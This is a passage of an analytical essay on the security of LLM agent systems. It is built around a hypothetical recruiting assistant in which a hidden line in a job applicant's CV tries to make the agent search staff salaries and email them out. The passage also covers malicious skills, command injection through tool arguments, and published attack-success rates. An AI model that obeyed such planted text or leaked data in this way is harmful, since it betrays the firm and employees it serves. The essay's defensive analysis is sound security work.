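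Splitting the work among several agents can help or hurt, depending on where the designer divides it. It is natural to divide it by task, so that one agent screens CVs, another searches staff records and a third writes mail. Each agent then has a short set of instructions, and the developers can improve each agent separately. But if the agents treat each other's messages as instructions, the hidden line can pass from the screening agent to the mail agent, in a message that may not show that an applicant wrote it.

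Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, blame the insecurity of agents in general on "architectural coupling", in which weak isolation lets a vulnerability in one layer spread to the others. They reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% concerned the layer that takes in text and other input, and only 4.7% the layer that acts through tools and code. The diagnosis is plausible, but most of the research behind it examines how attacks get into an agent, and little examines what the agent's tools then do.

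Dividing authority gives firmer protection than dividing tasks. Suppose that the agent reading CVs has no tools and that the mail agent accepts only a candidate number and a score. The text of the hidden line then cannot reach the mail agent. Requiring two agents to agree before any mail goes out provides separation of privilege only if their decisions are independent. If both agents read the CV, their decisions are not independent, because the same line may influence both.

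### Parts from outside

OpenClaw and similar systems gain new abilities from skills, which are packages of instructions that may also contain programs. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offered more than a million skills by May 2026. Developers make skills easy to add because that ease is much of the appeal, and because users faced with many permission requests tend to approve them all.

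Phones isolate every new app by default, but skills run with the agent's full privileges. A malicious skill could replace a trusted tool with a doctored version, and the agent would run the attacker's program the next time it called that tool. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills.

Pirch and colleagues propose that the runtime lock its list of tools so that skills cannot change it, record where each tool came from, and enforce the permissions that each skill declares. A weather skill would then have no access to private email. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access until someone grants it. The firm would lose some convenience because someone would have to decide what each skill needs. If people received too many permission requests, they would go back to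 approving everything.

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, adds choices that a developer may not think of as security decisions. These include which software libraries the product depends on, whether it shares infrastructure with other customers, where its data came from and whether it keeps learning after release. Problems with open-source software that ChatGPT depended on once exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details without any prompt injection.

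The recruiting firm would face similar choices if it ran its own model. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file, so a firm that loads a downloaded model may also run someone else's code. A format that stores only the model's numbers avoids this. A digital signature helps show who supplied the file, but not whether it is safe.

The firm also has to decide who may use the serving interface, the network address at which the model accepts requests. Leaving it open lets developers connect new programs easily, but an intruder on the office network could also send requests directly, without submitting a CV. Requiring a login takes some setup time but doesn't limit what the recruiter can do.

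### One CV under three designs

Assume the worst about the model: it follows the hidden text every time. The design still determines what the applicant can get.

| What the hidden text asks for | One model with every tool | Reader with no tools and a fixed output format | Permission check outside the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A higher score for the applicant | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
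| A lower score for a rival | Succeeds if the model reads both CVs together | Fails | Succeeds if the model reads both CVs together |
| A search of staff salaries | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| An email with the salaries | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

When one model has every tool, the recruiter asks for a shortlist, and the model reads the CV, looks up the salaries and emails them to the applicant. Ordinary access control doesn't block any of these steps, because the firm gave the assistant permission for each one. The design sacrifices no usefulness, since the recruiter can ask any question about a candidate and have the assistant act on the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who analyze their own example of a CV-screening assistant, mention only a practical limit, that a model may not cope with more than a few dozen CVs at once.

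In the design with a reader, each CV goes to a separate model with no tools. That model may return only three values: years of experience as a whole number, yes or no for a degree, and a score from 0 to 10. Ordinary code rejects anything else, and the model with tools sees only these values. The hidden line can still raise a weak candidate's score to 10, though the applicant could also attempt this by inventing work experience. It cannot lower a rival's score, because each reader sees only one CV.

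This protection depends entirely on the format. If a developer later adds a short comment field, the hidden line can pass through it to the model that has the tools. The actions that follow from a score also matter. If the firm automatically invites everyone who scores above 8, a corrupted score can still trigger an email, although only the standard invitation.

With the fixed format, the recruiter can no longer discuss a CV with the assistant. The assistant cannot explain a gap in someone's career or point out an unusual achievement that has no field. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues restore some of this ability with a template. The privileged model writes a sentence with blanks, such as a comparison of one candidate's experience with the others', and a program fills them in with values from the readers. The researchers concede that a good template may take significant effort from the user.

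The permission check lets the main model read the CV but then restricts what it may do. David C credits the rule to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, who proposed that once a language model has read someone's text, it may do only what that person may do. Let R be the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs from the earlier salary example, with each tool counted as a resource, and let P be the set of people whose text is in the token stream. The check allows the model to use a resource r only if (p, r) is in R for every p in P.

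New text can add someone to P but cannot remove anyone, so it can only reduce what the model may do. At the start, P contains only the recruiter, who may search staff records and send the firm's mail. When the assistant opens the CV, the applicant joins P. The applicant may not search staff records or send the firm's mail, so the check refuses both the salary search and the email, however persuasive the CV is.

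However, if the assistant searched the staff records before it opened the CV, the salaries may already be in the stream. The check then has to cover every way data can leave, including the images on the recruiter's page. The applicant can still distort the assessment the recruiter reads.

The drawback is that the assistant can't complete tasks that require both reading a stranger's text and using the firm's own powers, and these tasks are much of the reason for having it. After reading a CV, it can no longer look for an interviewer or send an invitation. The recruiter has to do this or start a fresh session that does not contain the CV. The check also needs an accurate record of who wrote each text. If a colleague forwards the CV and the system records the colleague as its author, the applicant gains the colleague's permissions.

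Designers can allow exceptions through what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls endorsement, in which the system treats selected outside data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, the assistant might accept an interview time that the applicant proposes. Deciding securely when to allow such exceptions is a long-standing problem. CaMeL, a research system from Google and ETH Zurich, takes a related approach by running the model's plan through an interpreter that enforces a policy.

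Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that none of their patterns secures a general-purpose agent, and they think it unlikely that such an agent can give reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications instead. This limits how much of the weakness can be blamed on developers' architectural choices. A firm that wants an assistant to read anything and do anything has no safe design to choose, so the flaw lies in the decision to build that product. David C likewise says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

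## The case that the weakness lies in the model

Both of the safer designs for the recruiting product assume that the model always follows a stranger's hidden instruction. If it never did, the salaries would be safe even with every tool connected. This is the basis of a rival explanation, that AI-based systems are insecure because outsiders can manipulate the model inside them. On this view, security depends mainly on training. A laboratory can show a model many documents with planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task, in the hope that it will also ignore planted instructions it has never seen. Few product developers can do this themselves, so if this explanation is right, their choice of supplier matters more than advice on how to connect the parts of a system.

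### Why a database can be fixed

In an article for the NCSC, David C argues that the fault is inside the model. Parameterised queries work because a database engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query. Engineers can use a similar distinction against buffer overflows, attacks in which too much input spills into parts of memory where it doesn't belong. Some ARM processors counter these attacks by tagging memory according to its purpose and enforcing the tags.

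A language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C concludes that the usual remedies, such as marking which text is data or training the model to put instructions first, are attempts to add one. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak because attackers can endlessly reword an attack. Developers may therefore never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

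David C says only that this is "very possible", and the caution is justified. Without a built-in boundary, the model isn't guaranteed to behave correctly, but we can't infer from this how often it will misbehave. A model with no boundary could in principle follow a planted instruction only once in a million attempts. The argument also applies equally to every language model, so we can't use it to explain why some resist attacks better than others.

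The NCSC article favours secure design, in which ordinary code limits the damage a confused model can do, and does not conclude that security depends mainly on training. David C sees some value in techniques that make injection harder, but warns readers about products that claim to "stop" it.

The article also partly supports the argument about missing guidance. David C has met many security professionals with web experience who assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection, and lists developer awareness as a key first step. Someone who makes that assumption may look for an equivalent of the parameterised query and trust whatever resembles one. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the technique was first described, and became rare once breaches had led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection. Recovery may be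 harder this time if, as David C argues, there is no complete remedy to build into the defaults.

### How much models differ

Training seems to make a difference to some kinds of attack. In *ORBIT*, a framework for testing multi-agent systems, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) also tested four models as lone agents operating a web browser. They gave each agent 100 harmful tasks and no added defences, and a language model judged the results.

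| Model | Attack succeeded | Agent took at least some harmful action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 42% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 43% |

With 100 tasks per model, the margins of error overlap for the first two models and for the last two. The results are therefore better evidence of a gap between the two pairs than of a ranking of all four models. Qwen and Llama took harmful actions about equally often, but Llama completed more of the tasks.

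Hagag and colleagues call safety training the strongest predictor of a model's baseline safety. This is a reasonable interpretation, since safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and Sonnet refused 99% of the tasks at the planning stage while Llama refused 57%. But the researchers compared finished models, which also differ in size and developer, and did not vary the training. They also used fixed attacks, so a persistent user who reworded the requests might have got past more of the refusals.

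A bigger problem with applying these results to prompt injection is that the user in this test asked for something harmful, so the model could protect itself by recognizing a harmful request. With prompt injection, the user wants something legitimate and a stranger's text interferes. The model has to recognize that an instruction comes from the wrong source, and the instruction may look harmless. For example, "Send the salary list to this address" is a routine request from a payroll manager, so a model that is very good at refusing harmful requests could still follow it when it appears in a CV.

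AI laboratories publish more directly relevant figures. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people wrote prompt injections against leading models, then selected 1,804 attacks that worked on many of those models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent might, for example, leak private data or send money. The table shows how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts.

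| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

These rates are low, and Gray Swan measured them without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection. However, the attackers were targeting other models, and a model can resist such attacks more easily than ones written specifically for it. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions because attackers tailor their text to the target, and those models usually do worse.

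The rates also depend on which attacks are included. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic had also changed how some blocked requests were handled, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

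*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released on 7 October for its GPT-6 Sol model. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections, in which the person typing tries to override the developer's instructions, compared with 97.13% of indirect ones, which are planted in outside material. The 2.87% of indirect injections that succeeded cannot be compared with Anthropic's figures, because the rate depends on the attacks in the test. The gap between OpenAI's two figures is more informative, because it shows that the model is weaker against indirect injections, the kind a job applicant could attempt.

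Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 for vetted users, and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. It also found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. Anthropic's summary put Mythos 5 between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use, and reported the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both accounts can be right, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

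The same model can also be far more vulnerable in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Even a model's resistance to attack therefore depends partly on design decisions, such as whether the agent works through a graphical interface.

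### Attackers who try again

An attacker can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 2% and a dishonest applicant sends the recruiting firm 50 CVs under different names. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Better training still helps. In the Gray Swan test, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.1% per attempt. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would give the applicant only about a 5% chance, and reaching 64% would take roughly 1,000 attempts. That might deter someone who has to prepare every CV by hand, but it would matter less to someone who can automate the work.

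Real attempts are rarely independent. If each attack on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt. VentureBeat reports that it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. A likely reason is that 17.8% is an average over situations where the attack often works and others where it almost never does, and repetition achieves little in the second kind. In the recruiting example, if half of all firms have a 4% risk per CV and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 CVs succeeds against a randomly chosen firm falls from 64% to about 44%.

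The shortfall is smaller in the Gray Swan results. If attempts were independent, Fable 5's rate would have risen from 0.6% after one attempt to 8.6% after 15, but the measured rate was 6.5%.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker may learn from each failure and improve the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested published model-level defences and showed that attackers who adapt in this way could defeat most of them, usually more than 90% of the time. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and a firm that notices the early failures, such as the first few suspicious CVs, may be able to stop it.

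An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many targets. Anthropic gives the example of one email with hidden text sent to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the attempts are independent. Independence affects how the successes are spread. If every inbox uses the same model in the same way, most such emails may fail everywhere, while an occasional one succeeds in hundreds of inboxes.

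Laboratories have reported better results since the work by Nasr and colleagues, including against attackers who adapt. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of such situations. According to the same article, OpenAI had admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

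These results are evidence that training has some effect. But no finite set of attacks could show that a model will withstand an attacker with more time or better ideas than the testers had.

### Two conditions of the same theft

When a hidden line in a CV leads to the theft of salaries, two things have gone wrong. The model followed the line, and the design let it reach the salaries and send them out. The probability of theft from one CV can be written as

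P(theft) = P(model follows the line) × P(theft, if it follows the line)

Training mainly reduces the first factor, and architecture mainly reduces the second. If either is zero, this theft cannot happen, so it makes little sense to argue over which one is the root cause of this kind of failure. Experiments that change the design around a fixed model can measure how much the second factor contributes.

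Some failures depend almost entirely on one condition. An applicant who uses hidden text to get a higher score succeeds in all three designs compared earlier, because the model is there to produce a score. Unless the firm has a person check the scores, its protection depends on how well the model resists the hidden text. By contrast, training a model to ignore strangers' instructions would not prevent the earlier confused-deputy failure, in which an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries.

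The two views conflict over what developers should rely on. A firm can remove the assistant's access to staff records and confirm the change in its own code and settings, but it can only estimate how often the model will follow planted text. That estimate may no longer hold when the supplier releases a new version or attackers find a new approach. Removing a dangerous permission is therefore the more dependable fix when the product can work without it.

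The case for relying on training is strongest for general-purpose assistants, which none of the design patterns from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues can secure. These assistants have to depend more on the model's own resistance to attacks, and cutting the success rate from 2% to 0.1% per attempt could prevent many thefts. Choosing a more resistant model is also a design decision, and published comparisons can help developers make it.

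Anthropic, which has a strong interest in showing that training works, does not rely on training alone. Its system card describes software that inspects the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In Claude Code's default mode, a second check can block dangerous actions. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But the layers may miss the same kinds of attack, and an attacker who finds one of these could get past both far more often. Withholding a permission from the agent limits what an attack can do even if neither layer recognizes the attack.

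## The case that ordinary coding errors are to blame

A third explanation for insecure AI-based systems is that most of their weaknesses are ordinary coding errors, which programmers were making long before language models existed. An attacker who finds such an error in the code around a model doesn't need to fool the model. In the recruiting product, the page that compares the wrong two numbers lets any recruiter open any CV, however well the model resists hidden instructions and however few tools it has. If most weaknesses are like this, developers would gain more from code review, testing and fast updates than from architectural advice or a more resistant model.

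### What the advisories record

People who find a vulnerability in open-source software often publish a security advisory on GitHub. It names the affected package, rates the severity and usually gives a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 by searching for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". The advisories contained 99 different CWE codes. These were the most common:

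| Weakness | What goes wrong | Advisories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code injection | The program runs outside text as code | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization | The program rebuilds stored objects from data that an attacker may have written, which can make it run the attacker's code | 22 |
| Command injection | Outside text changes a command that the program sends | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | The same, with a command for the operating system | 19 |
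| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs a script that an outsider supplied | 19 |
| Path traversal | A file name from outside leads to a file beyond the permitted folder | 18 |

Three of the next four are ways to exhaust a computer's resources, and the other is SQL injection.

Shifat and colleagues conclude that software for language models inherits established weaknesses, and find no new class of coding weakness. The evidence supports the inheritance finding well, although 35 of the 295 advisories concern packages they judged unrelated to language models. The evidence against a new class is weaker, because people who file advisories choose a code from an existing catalogue and would probably give a new kind of weakness the closest existing code.

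Familiar weaknesses can still be dangerous. About 20% of the severity ratings in this collection were "critical". *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes that involved AI agents, reports that 10.9% of 13,199 other GitHub advisories were rated critical. The comparison is rough because the two collections cover different periods and kinds of software.

A larger problem is that advisories cover only the problems people report, and each one is about particular versions of a package. Nobody would file one about the recruiting firm's decision to let one model both search the candidate database and send email, because that decision isn't part of any package. People usually wouldn't file one about a model that sometimes follows hidden instructions either, since there may be no patch to announce. The count is therefore good evidence about what programmers get wrong in open-source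 packages, but much weaker evidence about what makes finished products insecure.

### One advisory under two schemes

Shifat and colleagues then used a different scheme, OWASP's 2025 list of risks, to reclassify a random sample of 100 of the 260 advisories about packages with some connection to language models. Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more of the list's categories, and their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.76).

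Forty-four percent of the advisories in the sample fell into the supply chain category, which covers compromised or vulnerable models, data, tools and software packages. Twenty percent involved excessive agency, meaning a model has too much autonomy or too many permissions, and 18% involved prompt injection. Thirty-seven percent of the advisories fell into several categories. Seven combined prompt injection, excessive agency and improper output handling, in which a program uses a model's output without checking it.

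In one of these, an attacker's text influences the arguments a model gives to a tool, which forwards them to a component that executes them. The CWE code that most often accompanies excessive agency is command injection, a textbook coding error. A version of the recruiting product shows how both descriptions can be correct.

Suppose the product has a tool that converts CVs to plain text by inserting a file name supplied by the model into an operating system command. An applicant's hidden line causes the model to supply a file name with a second command attached, and the server runs both. A programmer would see a missing check on the file name and could fix the tool by passing the name separately, so that the operating system never reads it as part of a command. The problem an architect would see is that a model that reads strangers' text controls a tool with access to the whole server.

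The programmer's repair stops the second command. But the hidden line could still make the model request a different file, such as the salary list, and the repaired tool would convert it as specified. Restricting the tool to the uploaded CV would prevent this and also limit the damage if the programmer had missed a way to attach a command. The product therefore has both a bug and a design flaw, but an advisory might describe only the attack that someone found.

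The CWE code describes the fault in the code, while the OWASP category describes how that fault becomes dangerous in a system with a language model. Neither scheme records whether the weakness would remain if every part were coded correctly, which is the test for whether there is also a design flaw.

### Whether "supply chain" is about architecture

Shifat and colleagues treat all the OWASP categories as architectural, including supply chain, which is by far the largest. One example is an advisory about spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software. An attacker could put code into a prompt template, and the library would run it. The advisory's CWE code is for code injection, but they file it under supply chain because the weakness reaches other applications through the library.

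For the library's maintainers, however, this is a fault in their own code. The supply chain label only describes how the fault got into someone else's application. Most advisories in GitHub's database concern packages that other programmers install, so almost any bug listed there could count as a supply chain problem for someone. The CWE codes in this category are correspondingly mixed, including operating-system command injection in nine advisories and missing authentication in six.

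Some decisions about third-party components are architectural, such as whether an agent may install new skills while it is running and which privileges those skills receive. A bad choice here is a design flaw even if every available skill is harmless today. Using a well-maintained library that turns out to contain a bug is different, because a designer can hardly avoid using libraries. The 44% figure combines both situations, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the weakness comes from design.

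Excessive agency and improper output handling are better indicators of design flaws, since they concern what a model may do and what happens to its output. Excessive agency applies to 20 of the 100 advisories and improper output handling to 12. Eight advisories fall into both categories, so 24 fall into at least one. This count is still only a rough indicator, because a designer may have planned a check on the output that a programmer then coded badly.

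The share also depends on the software and on how researchers sort the records. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 advisories about that framework by the part of the system where the vulnerable operation occurs. About half concerned the gateway that connects OpenClaw's parts or the adapters that receive messages from outside services. Only 6.0% concerned the distribution of plugins and skills, which accounted for all the supply chain findings, and 2.3% concerned the text that the model reads.

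Another 77 advisories were about the filter that decides which commands may run. Suwansathit and colleagues trace these to one premise, that software can tell what a command does by analysing its text. Attackers found many ways to write a command so that the filter misread it. Developers could patch each one as a parsing bug, but as long as the premise remained, someone could find another. A count of advisories would therefore record this one bad design decision as 77 problems.

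The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and another 150 followed in less than two weeks as more researchers examined the popular new framework. A part of the system may have few advisories because it is secure or because researchers have examined it less.

### When the attack needs the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, separated attacks that depend on a model's behaviour from those that would work without it. From three public databases, they collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people to find vulnerabilities in AI software. Five security researchers then examined how an attacker would exploit each vulnerability.

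They judged that 2,772 cases had nothing to do with language models, which left 116. In 75 of these, the software was part of a language-model system, but the attack didn't need the model to do anything. For example, an attacker might exploit a path traversal bug through an ordinary web request. In the other 41, the attack depended on the model's behaviour.

Only 1.4% of the 2,888 vulnerabilities depended on what a language model did, which is some of the best evidence that ordinary coding errors are to blame. But the 230 components include general machine learning frameworks that many people use without any language model. Among the 116 cases connected to language models, 35% depended on what the model did.

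In 20 of the 41 cases, a program ran code or an expression that the model had written. In seven it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven the model chose a tool or its arguments. In the remaining seven, the program displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. About two-thirds of the 41 have CWE codes for injection or for running untrusted code. These are old kinds of error, but here they occur at connections that exist only because someone added a model.

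Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 vulnerabilities were critical, a much higher share than among the others they examined. The abstract and main text give different figures for the gap, and 41 cases are too few for a precise estimate. A higher share is plausible, because a program that runs whatever a model writes can give an attacker control of the computer.

The researchers also tested how hard the vulnerabilities were to repair, using all 20 combinations of five AI repair tools and four language models. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every test attack and the software still worked normally. To make the tests repeatable, they replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model in the software under repair.

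On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the vulnerabilities that ran through a model's behaviour, compared with 36.6% of the other 75. The odds ratio was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96), where 1 would mean no difference. When the researchers controlled for all their other factors, including programming language, severity and year, the ratio was 0.78. They give no interval for this figure, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

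The size of the gap also varied between tools. The best combination, the coding agent OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54% of the first group and 56% of the second. The averages include much weaker results from GPT-4o, an older model, and are weak evidence of how well human developers or newer models would do.

The size of the developers' own patches is another measure of difficulty. The median patch changed 43 lines for the 41 cases that ran through the model and 14 lines for the other 75, but only one file in both groups. If a bug is something developers can fix locally, as Peterson proposed, many of the 41 look like bugs, though fairly large ones.

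However, a local patch can correct a poor design decision. In one case, a program ran database queries written by a model, and an attacker could use them to create files. An AI repair tool blocked queries that contained certain words, but this also blocked harmless queries. The human developers instead made the database engine refuse the dangerous operations, however the query was worded. Their patch moved the check from the model's text to the point where the program acts on it, the kind of change that advocates of secure architecture recommend.

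An ordinary bug can also affect a model indirectly. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) includes a preliminary study of 52 vulnerabilities in open-source software that agents use. The researchers ran vulnerable and fixed versions under the same conditions and traced the differences. In tests on real agent frameworks, some effects stayed inside the underlying program, while others reached the results the model reads, so how far a coding error spreads can depend on how the parts connect.

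### Whether bugs gather where the design is poor

Research on software architecture suggests another reply to those who blame coding errors, which is that bugs may be more common where the design is poor. If a confusing design makes programmers more likely to make mistakes, then finding many bugs does not rule out bad architecture as the underlying cause. The four studies discussed below examined browsers, web servers, databases and other conventional software, but no AI-based systems.

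Feng, Kazman and colleagues (2016), in *Towards an Architecture-centric Approach to Security Analysis*, studied ten open-source projects, including Chromium, PHP and the web server Tomcat. They reconstructed how each project's files depended on one another and how often the files had changed together. They then searched for four patterns of poor design, which they call hotspots:

- An unstable interface is a file that many others rely on and that often changes along with them.
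- A modularity violation occurs when files with no visible connection repeatedly change together.
- Improper inheritance includes cases where a general component depends on a specialized version of itself.
- A cross-module cycle makes supposedly independent groups of files depend on each other.

Most of the projects did not label security bugs reliably, so the researchers trained a classifier on 1,499 issue summaries from Chromium. In tests on another 375, the classifier was right about more than 90% of the summaries it marked as security-related.

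The reported correlations between hotspots and security bugs range from 0.861 to 0.988, with an average of 0.92. On average, files involved in an unstable interface had almost five times as many security bugs as the average file in their project. For the three projects with usable records of CVEs (publicly registered vulnerabilities), the correlations were 0.689, 0.776 and 0.987.

The first set of figures looks more decisive than it is, because the researchers did not correlate individual files. They put all files with the same number of hotspots into a group, calculated the average number of security bugs in each group, and correlated those averages with the number of hotspots. Averaging removes most of the variation between files that hotspots don't explain. If the correlation across individual files is *r* and the files fall into equal groups of *n*, the correlation between group averages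 is roughly

*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*n*)

With *r* = 0.2 and *n* = 100, the formula gives about 0.90. A weak relationship between hotspots and security bugs in individual files could thus produce the kind of figure that Feng and colleagues report. Real groups differ in size, so the formula cannot recover the true correlation for any project.

The hotspots may also be partly a result of the security bugs they are supposed to explain. Feng and colleagues define unstable interfaces and modularity violations partly by how often files change together. If developers repeatedly change the same two files together to fix security bugs, those fixes can help the pair qualify as a hotspot.

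This objection applies less to the other two patterns because they concern how files depend on each other. Files with improper inheritance had 178% more security bugs than the average file, and those in cross-module cycles had 110% more. However, these figures are not adjusted for file size, and a long file has more room for mistakes and probably more connections to other files. An earlier study by some of the same researchers adjusted for length and still found more bugs in hotspots, but it looked at bugs in general rather than security bugs specifically.

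Feng and colleagues argue that hotspots do more than mark files with many bugs of every kind, because general bugs and security bugs did not consistently correlate well. In the Camel project, for example, their correlation was 0.594. But hotspots correlated at about 0.96 with both kinds of bug. If all three figures came from the same group averages, the correlation between the two kinds of bug would have to be at least 0.83. The researchers therefore seem to have compared figures calculated in different ways, so the lower correlation does little to rule out the possibility that hotspots simply mark files with many bugs of every kind.

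They acknowledge that correlation does not prove causation and that coding practices, poor communication or rapidly changing requirements could explain the pattern. A difficult feature that is constantly revised could easily produce both tangled files and security bugs.

Sultana, Codabux and Williams (2020), in *Examining the Relationship of Code and Architectural Smells with Software Vulnerabilities*, looked for a similar relationship in Tomcat, Android and the web-service framework CXF. A "smell" is a sign of a possible deeper problem in the code, such as a class (a unit of code) that does too much. Architectural smells concern the relationships between parts, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle.

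All 293 vulnerable classes had at least one smell, but so did about 97% of the classes with no reported vulnerability. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the three systems separately, but it was when the systems were combined, with an odds ratio of 16.58. That large ratio depends on a statistical correction, because there were no vulnerable classes without smells. Even if smells and vulnerabilities were unrelated, only about eight vulnerable classes would be expected to have no smells.

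The results for particular smells are more informative. Classes that did too much, or were very large or complex, were significantly more common among the vulnerable classes in all three systems. Poor design could explain this, but size could explain it equally well. Sultana and colleagues did not test whether large, badly designed classes are vulnerable more often than well-designed classes of the same length.

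They conclude that architectural smells had no significant relationship with vulnerabilities, but their detailed results are mixed. Circular dependencies between packages showed no relationship in any system. Unhealthy inheritance, which resembles one of Feng and colleagues' hotspots, was significantly more common in vulnerable classes in Tomcat and Android, but not in CXF, which had only 28 vulnerable classes. The study therefore gives some support to one of Feng and colleagues' patterns, but not to a general link between architecture and vulnerabilities.

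### Vulnerabilities in the security design itself

Hotspots and smells concern how easily developers can understand and change code, and do not show whether a system has suitable security measures. *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities Related to Architectural Security Tactics* (Santos, Peruma and colleagues, 2017) examined such measures directly. A security tactic is a reusable design solution, such as authenticating users or validating input.

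The researchers analysed 1,780 vulnerabilities in Chromium, PHP and the email program Thunderbird. Two experts read the reports and the repaired code, and the team compared their decisions with a classification based on CWE codes. The two methods agreed in 88% to 93% of cases. Many disagreements arose because a CWE code can describe the cause of a vulnerability, its consequence or only its broad category. The team settled these cases in a group review.

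Between 38% and 43% of the vulnerabilities in each project involved a security tactic, but these figures include cases in which the design was sound and a programmer implemented it incorrectly. The researchers also counted 121 cases of vulnerable third-party code under a tactic called "limit exposure", which raises the same difficulty as the supply chain category in the study of AI software.

Santos and colleagues found little sign that vulnerabilities involving tactics needed larger repairs than others, as one might expect if they were deep design problems. The number of changed files did not differ significantly in any project. The number of changed lines differed significantly only in Thunderbird, where it averaged 113 for vulnerabilities involving tactics and 93 for the rest. The researchers did not adjust for file size or how often a file changed, either of which could affect the size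 of a repair. A small repair may also leave the underlying design problem in place.

*An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities*, a 2019 follow-up by Santos, Tarrit and colleagues, divides the weaknesses into three types. An omission is a missing tactic, a commission is an unsuitable choice of tactic, and a realization weakness is a faulty implementation of a suitable one. By the definition used so far, omissions and commissions are design flaws and realization weaknesses are mostly bugs. Of the 727 CWE catalogue entries examined, 223 involved security tactics, and nearly two-thirds of those were realization weaknesses. Each entry describes a kind of weakness, so these proportions do not show how often each of the three types occurs in real software.

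In their catalogue, Santos and colleagues classify injection and unsafe deserialization as weaknesses in security tactics. Under that scheme, the most common coding errors in Shifat and colleagues' advisories would be architectural weaknesses. Someone could therefore use the same records to argue that AI software suffers mainly from bad code or mainly from bad architecture, depending on the classification scheme.

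The 2019 study also looked for the causes of 632 vulnerabilities that involved tactics. Most of the common types were faulty implementations, but a design can make such faults more likely. Some vulnerabilities in Chromium and Thunderbird arose because a piece of code did not call the function that checked where a request came from. In one case, Thunderbird's developers had removed the call while fixing an unrelated problem. For several vulnerabilities, the developers discussed moving scattered checks to one central place, so that each part of the program would no longer have to call them itself.

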